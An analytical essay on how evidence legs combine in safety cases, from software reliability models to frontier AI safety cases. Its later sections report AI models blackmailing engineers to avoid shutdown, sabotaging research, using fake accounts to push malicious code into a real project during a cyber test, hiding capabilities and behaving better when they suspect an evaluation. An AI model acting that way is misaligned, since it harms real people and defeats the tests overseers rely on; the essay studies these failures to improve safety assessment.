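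However, the assessor does not know A's pfd or B's chance of being imperfect exactly, and doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the plant, in which case A's pfd is 1 in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. There is a 10% chance that they misunderstood it, in which case A's pfd is 1 in 100 and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two averages gives about 6 in 100,000, but the correct figure, found by multiplying within each case and then averaging, is about 50 in 100,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) followed up with a more conservative treatment of the same kind of system in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*.

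For Littlewood and Rushby, evidence that software is perfect could include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and a record of clean tests. By raising θ, such a proof can make a long test record more useful. But when choosing θ, the assessor must allow for the chance that the specification is wrong.

### From more tests to a second leg

Salako and Zhao's results concern additional evidence within a single leg, but Bayes' rule works in the same way for another batch of tests as for another leg. With the beliefs in the table of 10,000 systems, two batches of tests give these results:

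| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 50,000 clean tests | 97.5% |
| 150,000 clean tests | 94.4% |
| Both batches | 91.0% |

Each batch raises confidence on its own, but adding either batch to the other lowers confidence, as with the two reports about Carnap's chess tournament. If the batches counted as separate legs, this would be a reversal in both directions. An assessor might well count them separately if different teams ran them, even though the doubt about correlation applies to both.

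The Klotz model itself does not extend to a proof, because λ relates one test result to the next. The formula for fault-free systems does have a counterpart, though. Write s for the probability that a system is safe and passes both legs, and f for the probability that it is unsafe and has a shared flaw. If no other unsafe system passes both legs, then:

confidence after both legs ≥ s ÷ (s + f)

In the reconstruction of Littlewood and Wright's example, s is 0.85% and f is 0.03%, which gives 96.6%. An assessor who can justify a lower limit for s and an upper limit for f can calculate a worst case for the two legs without supplying the other numbers in the network.

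Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations of a clean record. In the example with a φ2 of 1%, a second 50,000 clean tests would lower confidence from 97.5% to 96.5%. If the assessor instead checked the oracle, perhaps by planting known faults to see whether it caught them, and this halved φ2, confidence would rise to 98.6%.

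## 2015 to 2026: rules for combining legs, and whether they allow a fall

Littlewood and Wright's network needs twelve numbers for only two legs, and a full safety case may contain thousands of claims and pieces of evidence. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed simpler rules that calculate a combined figure from an assessor's confidence in each leg. Some of these rules, but not all, can give a lower figure when the assessor adds a favourable leg. This fall is often unrelated to the effect that Littlewood and Wright found.

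### Noisy-OR

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, consider the claim that a system is fit for use, supported by tests and by formal verification. They combine the two with a noisy-OR, a formula for an effect that any of several causes can produce. Each leg gets two numbers. One is the assessor's confidence in the leg's own evidence, g, and the other is how strongly that evidence would support the claim if it were sound, p:

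doubt after both legs = (1 − p₁ × g₁) × (1 − p₂ × g₂)

In one of their examples, the first leg has a g of 0.8 and a p of 0.9, and the second has 0.7 for both. Separately, the legs would give 72% and 49% confidence, and together they give 86%. Neither bracket can be greater than one, so another leg can never increase doubt. When both values of p are 1, the formula multiplies the two legs' doubts, as Bloomfield and Littlewood did for independent legs. Guiochet and his co-authors also rule out contrary evidence from the start, so a leg can leave the assessor uncertain but cannot count against the claim.

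Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, apply the same formula to a proof and a set of tests for one algorithm. A correct proof would settle the claim, but nobody has fully reviewed this one, so they are 50% confident that it is correct. They are 90% confident in the test results but give the tests a strength of 17%, because no finite set of tests is likely to cover everything the algorithm might do. If there is no other reason to believe the claim, the proof alone gives 50% confidence in it, and the proof and tests together give 58%.

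Hobbs and his co-authors are mainly concerned that the usual tree diagram of a safety argument does not show when separate branches depend on the same person or piece of equipment. They became aware of the problem when someone discovered, after a safety case had been released, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. They therefore labelled the evidence in an example railway safety case with names, equipment and dates. Their program flagged that one approver had signed off a 29-page report in less than three hours. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top-level claim by 67.68%.

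A single shared weakness produces this large fall, but only because someone notices the suspicious approval and lowers the inputs. In a reversal, the favourable result itself makes the shared weakness a more likely explanation. A noisy-OR can't represent this, because a good result in one leg never changes the other leg's numbers.

### Dempster–Shafer rules

Dempster–Shafer theory divides an assessor's opinion of a leg into three shares that add up to one: that the leg is sufficient to support the claim, that it is insufficient, and that the assessor doesn't know. Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2013. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA review of twelve methods, reproduce the 2013 method's main example. Two legs, testing and fault tree analysis, support the claim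 that a hazard has a probability below one in a million. Fault tree analysis traces the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard.

| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Testing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Both, by Yager's rule | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster's rule, which multiplies the shares of one leg by those of the other. This puts 0.19 on combinations where one leg is sufficient and the other is insufficient. The rule discards these conflicting combinations and scales up the rest, so the sufficient share becomes 0.66 ÷ 0.81, or 0.815. Ronald Yager's version counts the conflict as uncertainty, so the sufficient share stays at 0.66, which is lower than the share from the fault tree analysis alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby,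 a 2011 method by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski uses Yager's rule for arguments of this type.

Under Dempster's rule, a new leg can't reduce the sufficient share if its own sufficient share is at least as large as its insufficient share. Under Yager's rule, the new leg causes a fall whenever

uncertain share of the old leg × sufficient share of the new leg < sufficient share of the old leg × insufficient share of the new leg

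In the example, the inequality is 0.10 < 0.14. A strong first leg leaves little uncertainty, which makes the left-hand side small, so the strongest legs are the easiest to weaken. But neither rule allows confidence to fall if the new leg has no insufficient share. Yager's rule penalises disagreement between legs, but there is none in Littlewood and Wright's main example, where both results are favourable.

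### Subjective logic

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, a related system that can turn counts of evidence into opinions. If an assessor starts at 50% and then sees r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, confidence is usually

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

They propose two main ways of combining legs that support the same claim. For independent legs they use cumulative fusion, which adds up the counts. For dependent legs they use averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the counts. Suppose the first leg has 98 pieces of evidence for the claim and none against, which gives 99.0% confidence. Adding a smaller second leg has these effects:

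| Second leg | Confidence from it alone | Both, by cumulative fusion | Both, by averaging fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for, 0 against | 90% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| 8 for, 1 against | 82% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

With cumulative fusion, adding a second leg lowers confidence only if that leg contains some evidence against the claim. The second leg in the bottom row raises confidence from 50% to 82% on its own, so it is a supporting leg and the fall is technically a reversal. The fall is easy to explain, though, because the second leg's record of one failure in nine is worse than the first leg's record of none in 98.

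Averaging fusion lowers confidence even when all the evidence is favourable. If the second leg rests entirely on evidence the first has already used, it adds nothing and confidence ought to stay at 99.0%, but averaging pulls the figure towards the weaker leg. This fall results from the rule, so it tells an assessor nothing about the system.

Herd and her or his co-authors also have an operation for alternatives, called co-multiplication, which never lowers belief.

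In Herd and colleagues' example, beliefs of 0.76 and 0.57 in two protective measures combine to about 0.90, or 0.85 after an allowance for the strength of the inference. This calculation suits two different facts about a system, either of which would be enough to make it safe. It therefore fits two channels, where adding a second can't lower confidence, rather than two argument legs, which are evidence about the same fact.

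Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the independence their rules assume often fails in practice, for instance when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

### Counting the concerns that each leg eliminates

Bloomfield and Rushby's method of December 2025 starts from concerns, meaning scenarios in which the claim is false. Each leg eliminates some of them, and confidence rises by the amount of doubt removed. Two legs together eliminate every concern that either one eliminates. If testing gives 95% confidence, static analysis gives 90%, and the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, so confidence is 99.5%.

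If the legs are not independent, the combined confidence depends on how much the concerns they eliminate overlap. Two legs of 49% each give 74% if they are independent, 98% if they eliminate entirely different concerns, and 49% if they eliminate the same ones. Complete overlap is the worst case, and the combined confidence then equals that of the better leg. It can't fall lower, because a second leg can't bring back a concern that the first has eliminated.

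This is true of concerns, but confidence in the 2007 model also depends on the safe systems that a leg rejects. The reconstruction of Littlewood and Wright's main example, which started with 79,970 safe systems and 20,030 unsafe ones, makes the difference visible:

| Evidence | Unsafe systems eliminated | Unsafe systems left | Safe systems left | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | 99.85% | 30 | 79,970 | 99.96% |
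| Successful verification | 99.85% | 30 | 850 | 96.6% |
| Both | 99.85% | 30 | 850 | 96.6% |

Both legs eliminate the same 20,000 unsafe systems, so combining them does not change the share eliminated. Confidence falls because verification also rejects nearly all the safe systems. Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams cannot represent this effect because they contain only scenarios in which the claim is false.

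Applying the method mixes up the two measures. Bloomfield and Rushby take the confidence in a piece of evidence to be the probability of the claim given that evidence, which is the last column of the table. They then combine these probabilities as if they were shares of concerns eliminated. With Littlewood and Wright's published figures, the correct doubt is 1 in 30, but multiplying the doubts would give about 1 in 79,000, and the supposed worst case would give 1 in 2,700.

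The worst case comes from an inequality named after Maurice Fréchet. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at least as large as the probability of either one. But the probability of safety given the tests and the probability of safety given the proof concern the same event under different information, so the inequality does not limit the probability of safety given both.

When safe systems usually pass the second leg, confidence can fall only slightly, so the better leg's confidence is still a reasonable lower bound. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a Bayesian network when the parts of an argument depend on each other in complex ways. They cite Littlewood and Wright's network as an example for testing and formal verification.

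### When the legs may not be diverse

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, confidence falls in a different way. Their calculation for two legs assumes that the legs are diverse and independent enough, so they multiply the combined confidence by the assessor's confidence in that assumption. If the assessor is 90% confident in it, the result is 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the assumption is low, but here the result is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone.

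The multiplication gives the claim no credit at all if the legs turn out not to be diverse. Yet a lack of diversity would not damage the testing leg, which gave 95% before anyone thought of adding static analysis. If the assessor falls back on the better leg in that case, the calculation becomes:

0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%

The fall to 89.5% therefore results from the method of calculation. Under the original multiplication, the second leg would appear to help only if the assessor were more than about 95.5% confident in the diversity of the legs. The corrected figure still assumes that two legs give at least as much confidence as the better leg alone, so it does not rule out a real fall.

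### Claims that all have to be true

Confidence also falls when an argument gains another claim that must be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of an inability leg, an argument that an AI model would not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them. For 95% confidence overall, each component needed 99.3%, whether the seven confidences are multiplied or the seven doubts are added. An eighth component at 99.3% would lower the total to about 94.5%.

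The eighth component is not a second argument for the same claim, so the lower figure is not a reversal. If the conclusion always depended on that component, the earlier figure was too high and the lower one corrects it. If the component is a new requirement, the claim has become stricter.

An assessor who mistakes required steps for independent legs can greatly overestimate confidence in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss another of Barrett and colleagues' examples, the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system, with estimated confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. Every step has to succeed, so confidence in the claim is the product, about 22%. Treating the same figures as three independent legs would give about 96%.

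Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one component might make the target easier to reach. For example, two independent legs, each with 92% confidence, would give a component the 99.3% it needs. But if the two legs for each component overlapped completely, every component would stay at 92%, and confidence in all seven together would be 56%.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

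Graydon and Holloway doubted that anyone should rely on such calculations when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They found examples in which nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. In most of these examples, bad evidence lowers confidence too little, which is the opposite of a reversal.

In one example, Graydon and Holloway consider a system with 21 hazards. Ayoub and colleagues' method averages the support for the claims that engineers have dealt with each hazard. Graydon and Holloway then make the evidence for one hazard very poor, with a sufficient share of 0.05 and an insufficient share of 0.90. The sufficient share for the whole system drops only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the method averages the low value with those for the other twenty hazards.

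They also merge nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the sufficient share falls to 0.079. But this is the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, so how engineers label hazards matters, but much less than the published figure suggests.

Another method, by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, gives 89.5% confidence that a system is safe when the assessor is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. If confidence in the list drops to 0.1%, the method still gives 86%.

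Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. The best evidence was an experiment by Cyra and Górski, which tested one method with 31 master's students. The method's answers differed from the students' judgements by about one category on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. But Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters.

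Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies only after reviewers have checked that the argument is logically sound and resolved any evidence against it. A claim with almost no support would fail this check, so other claims could not hide its weakness. For the incomplete list of hazards, they multiply by confidence in the list, which gives 76.5% when that confidence is 85%. Multiplication is reasonable here because an argument that covers only some of the hazards does not establish safety, but it is not reasonable for diversity, because the first leg still supports the claim if that condition fails.

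Their reply deals with hidden bad evidence, but a case where the second leg lowers confidence could pass the same checks, because each leg is convincing on its own and there is no unfavourable result to resolve. Reviewers would have to ask whether a single mistake could have produced both favourable results. Graydon and Holloway advise readers to try extreme cases on any new method, and Littlewood and Wright's example would be a useful addition.

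### Checking the specification before testing

Bloomfield and Rushby also show how evidence about a possible shared flaw can strengthen an argument. They start from a network for testing in which a wrong specification usually leads to a wrong test oracle. They then add a check of whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. A correct specification has a 95% chance of a high rating, and a wrong one has a 20% chance. Their software gives these results:

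| | Without the check | After a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect systems that pass the tests | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct systems that pass the tests | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Confidence that the system is correct after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence that the system is correct after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

For this made-up example, Bloomfield and Rushby print a 30% probability that an incorrect system passes with a bad oracle, but they can't have used that figure. The probability with a correct oracle is 5%, so the average can't be as high as 33.07%. Their results require about 86% for the bad oracle. With the printed 30%, the check would still reduce the share of incorrect systems that pass by almost half, from 13.7% to 7.6%.

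The check works because it makes bad oracles less common among incorrect systems, where they would do the most harm. The share drops from about 35% to 10%. The check also carries little risk of a reversal. About 95% of correct systems would get a high rating, so even in the worst case the rating could reduce the odds that the system is correct by only about 5%.

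## 2024 to 2026: what the legs of an AI safety case have in common

Littlewood and Wright's two legs both depended on the same specification. Nobody has a complete specification for an AI model that answers questions on any subject, but the legs of its safety case can still share assumptions, mostly about how people test it. Applying the 2007 result to these legs is an inference, because the two 2024 papers that set out the legs do not make the connection. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how several arguments for one claim would combine.

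### What evidence each leg uses

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. The first three are inability, control and trustworthiness. In the paper's analogy, a diamond is safe from a robber who is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal. These arguments roughly match the inability, safeguard and propensity legs, except that the paper treats a model's own resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety rules, as part of trustworthiness, while in a safeguard leg that resistance belongs with the filters. In the fourth argument, a credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

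An inability leg uses capability tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work for cyberattacks. The developer first describes a way someone might do harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Testers then choose proxy tasks that are safe to run and should predict success at the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a practice system. The result supports the leg if the model does not lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

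Anthropic ran a more elaborate biology test before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it.

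Testers check a safeguard leg by trying to defeat the protections. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, describes tests by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works in general, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

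A propensity leg uses behavioural audits, in which auditors place the model in staged situations and score what it does, but it can also draw on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for claiming that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The grounds are the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained these particular models.

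### Drawing out the model's full ability

A capability test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. Goemans and colleagues make this a separate claim in their template. They expect evaluators to try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task).

The other two legs need the same effort. Clymer and colleagues ask for the same evidence about hidden ability in a control argument as in an inability argument. If testers get past the safeguards but get only a poor answer from the model, they may record the attack as harmless. In an audit, a model may fail to carry out a harmful plan that it would have managed with better tools. A dangerous model that testers have underestimated could therefore appear safe in all three legs.

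Developers sometimes build this dependence into the argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 follows its alignment assessment with a claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks. If the capability tests understated what the model could do, the alignment assessment would also be less trustworthy.

The biology test of Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to know whether testers have done enough. The teams in the test reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Some of the low feasibility scores may therefore reflect those products and tools.

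Fine-tuning helps reveal what a model can do, but Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not understand well when it reveals everything. The training examples may not suit the model, or an attacker may have better ones. They propose a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, moderately underestimating its abilities does not matter. This approach worked better for weaker models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, so they can no longer show such a margin.

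A model might also hold back on purpose. Goemans and colleagues described this as hypothetical in 2024, but Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

### Tests that differ from real use

Attackers may have more time than testers and better software for running the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that users together may put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than evaluators did. They also warn that a model may behave well in a short audit and drift when it runs for longer. If a model becomes dangerous only in projects that last for weeks, testers who use only short tasks could miss the ability in the capability tests, a slow jailbreak in the attacks on the safeguards, and the bad behaviour in the audit.

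Something similar happened when developers began to use chat models as agents, which take actions with software tools. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 was chats without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. But when the models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

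Kutasov and colleagues then tested several ways to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime when a test gave it the opportunity. The developers had trained the model before the blackmail scenario became public, so it could not have read about it. The average rates were:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
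|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the rate of misalignment measured in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Training on advice, which looks much less like the tests, improved results on a separate assessment. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

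Kutasov and colleagues call direct training of this kind risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. An unsafe model becomes more likely to produce a clean result, so by Bayes' rule a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. The mistake resembles copying a test oracle from a wrong specification, because training and test then agree for a reason that has little to do with safety. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak.

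Safeguards can also differ between a test and real operation. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is, the disclosure worsened the company's rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. It can weaken a safety case only if the model acts differently as a result. An unsafe model that did so could do badly on capability tests, refuse testers' jailbreaks more firmly than users', and behave well in audits. It would be the closest counterpart to the 30 flawed systems that pass both legs in the reconstruction of Littlewood and Wright's example. A separate filter is less exposed to this problem because it screens the text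 regardless of what the main model suspects.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the audited model's internal states, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

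The 43% excludes transcripts that scored 2 to 5, in which the signs of awareness were weak, or the model suspected a test but nothing connected the suspicion to what it did. Mythos 5.2 may therefore suspect a test more often than the figure indicates. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

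The 43% figure does not measure how much awareness changed the model's behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model act better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an assessor does not know how far to discount a clean audit.

A small experiment gives some idea. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to take a shortcut. In some runs the prompt began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

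| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but removed about four fifths of the newer one's shortcuts. If Fable 5.2 recognised every audit this clearly, auditors might see a shortcut rate near 7% while users got one near 34%. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one task. The line may also have worked partly as a hint about what the graders wanted.

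A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

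Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing that it was in a simulation may therefore have made the model more aggressive, or the belief may have been an excuse. Either way, an assessor cannot assume that a model that suspects a test will always look safer in an audit than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real.

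Newer models behaved better in AISI's follow-up work, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of the evaluation. A clean result would support a safety claim if it came from better training, but would offer almost no support if the models behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. Littlewood and Wright described a similar problem, in which a surprisingly clean series of tests could mean either a low pfd or a defective oracle.

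### Results that help one leg and hurt another

Besides sharing assumptions, the legs can interfere with each other directly. A refusal is a good result for a safeguard leg, but if testers record refused tasks as failures in a capability test, the model can look less able than it is. The same refusals then support both legs, even though they don't measure ability.

Developers can avoid this by testing a version that refuses less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports one evaluation that scored how well a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released a different model, so the assessor has to assume that safety training changed the released model's willingness but not its ability.

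Attacks on safeguards can also provide evidence about a model's ability. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer weakens the safeguard leg. If the answer is correct and dangerous, it also weakens the inability leg. If the answer is confident but useless, it slightly supports the inability leg, provided the testers drew out the best answer the model could give.

Inability can also make an audit less informative. A model that doesn't know how to sabotage a project won't do so whatever its inclinations, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable successor would do. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness as models improve. Developers would therefore depend most on audits when models are most capable and, judging by the recent Claude figures, most likely to suspect a test.

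The AISI incident began as a capability test, so the model's usual cyber safeguards were switched off, but its most important result concerned propensity. Anthropic had already disclosed other incidents in which models entered real systems during cyber evaluations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of them. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. In its Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic cites incidents in cyber evaluations as the reason it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

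### Legs for the same claim and for different harms

A reversal can occur only between legs that support the same claim, and many arguments in an AI safety case support different claims. Goemans and colleagues divide a full safety case into separate cases for different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a similar division in Anthropic's August report, which treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats. A clean biology test and a clean cyber test therefore support different claims, so no reversal can arise between them.

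In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, so the safety argument for those has no inability leg and depends on safeguards. Anthropic does not treat the model as able to help with novel weapons, and the same biological safeguards apply to them. The claim that Opus 5.5 will not help someone make a novel weapon therefore has both an inability leg and a safeguard leg.

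The legs that support a claim may also differ between two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but says only Fable has the strong cyber and biology safeguards needed for general release. A capability result therefore applies to both, while the argument from those safeguards applies only to Fable.

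All three legs can bear on the same claim when the danger is that the model itself causes harm. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers several pathways to catastrophe and states, for each, how much reassurance comes from the limits of Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its goals and values, and the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. It finds strong reassurance against pathways that require long and highly reliable execution, and less against harm from a single action.

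Developers have good reason to combine legs in this way. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments that a model is not pretending to be safe as "moderate" in strength, meaning that such arguments need support from others of similar strength to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Goemans and colleagues suggest researching how several sources of evidence that are inadequate alone might be adequate together.

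Clymer and colleagues consider shared failures mainly between AI systems that check one another. If one model acts and others monitor it, they may all make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, or a single jailbreak may affect them all. Training the monitors on different data can reduce this risk. These monitors are like the channels of a protection system, and adding one that does not interfere with the others cannot make harm more likely.

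The same is true of the protections behind the three legs. A harm that all three cover can occur only if the model is able to cause it, the safeguards fail, and the model is inclined to act, so a real improvement in any one protection makes the system safer or leaves it unchanged. A favourable test result changes only what the assessor knows, so it can still lower confidence if the condition for a reversal is met.

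## Deciding whether to add a leg to an AI safety case

Suppose a developer claims that a model will not cause serious harm of its own accord. The model has passed its inability tests, and the developer is considering a propensity audit as a second leg. Whether a clean audit would raise confidence depends on how often safe and unsafe models pass each leg.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. As far as the assessor knows, the model under review could be any one of 10,000. Of these, 9,000 are safe and 950 are unsafe in ways that tests usually expose. The other 50 are unsafe but behave well in every test, perhaps because they recognise tests and hide what they can and would do.

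| | Safe | Plainly unsafe | Unsafe but well behaved in tests | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 9,000 | 950 | 50 | 90% |
| Pass the inability tests | 5,400 (60%) | 95 (10%) | 50 (100%) | 97.4% |
| Pass the audit | 2,700 (30%) | 19 (2%) | 50 (100%) | 97.5% |
| Pass both | 1,620 | 2 | 50 | 96.9% |

Many safe models fail the inability tests because they could cause harm but would not. Many also fail the audit, which is strict enough to flag minor misconduct. Either leg alone raises confidence well above 90%, but confidence is lower with both legs than with either alone. The drop is small, but doubt grows by about a fifth.

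If safe models passed the audit 90% of the time instead of 30%, both legs together would give 98.9% confidence, and the audit would be a useful addition to the inability tests. But the audit alone would give 99.2%, so an assessor who started with the audit would lose confidence when the model passed the inability tests.

The dividing line follows from the condition for a reversal:

break-even pass rate = unsafe models that pass both legs ÷ unsafe models that pass the first leg

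Of the 145 unsafe models that remain after the inability tests, about 52, or 36%, would pass the audit. A clean audit therefore raises confidence if safe models that have passed the inability tests pass the audit more than about 36% of the time, and lowers it if they pass less often.

The result is sensitive to the number of unsafe models that behave well in tests. Suppose there are 200 of them, and 800 plainly unsafe ones:

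| | 50 well behaved in tests | 200 well behaved in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after the inability tests | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Confidence after the audit | 97.5% | 92.6% |
| Confidence after both | 96.9% | 88.9% |
| Confidence after both, if safe models pass the audit 90% of the time | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Break-even pass rate for the audit | 36% | 72% |

With 200 such models, two favourable results leave confidence below the 90% it started from.

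Training could turn the first situation into the second. Suppose a developer trains its models on scenarios that resemble the audit. Safe models now pass it 90% of the time, but 150 of the plainly unsafe models also learn to behave well in tests. Passing the audit now raises confidence instead of lowering it, but the two legs together give only 96.0% confidence, down from 96.9% before the training.

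These figures assume that, within each of the three groups, a model's result on one leg is independent of its result on the other. That may be wrong, because a safe model with little ability may also do less that an auditor would flag. If 40% of the safe models that passed the inability tests also passed the audit, adding the audit would raise confidence. But if all 19 plainly unsafe models that pass the audit also passed the inability tests, the break-even rate would rise to 48%.

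Adding a safeguard leg would take two steps, because safeguards change the system as well as the evidence. The assessor first reclassifies each model together with its safeguards, since a monitor that reliably stops harmful actions makes some unsafe systems safe. The assessor then gives each group a pass rate for the safeguard tests, as for any other leg.

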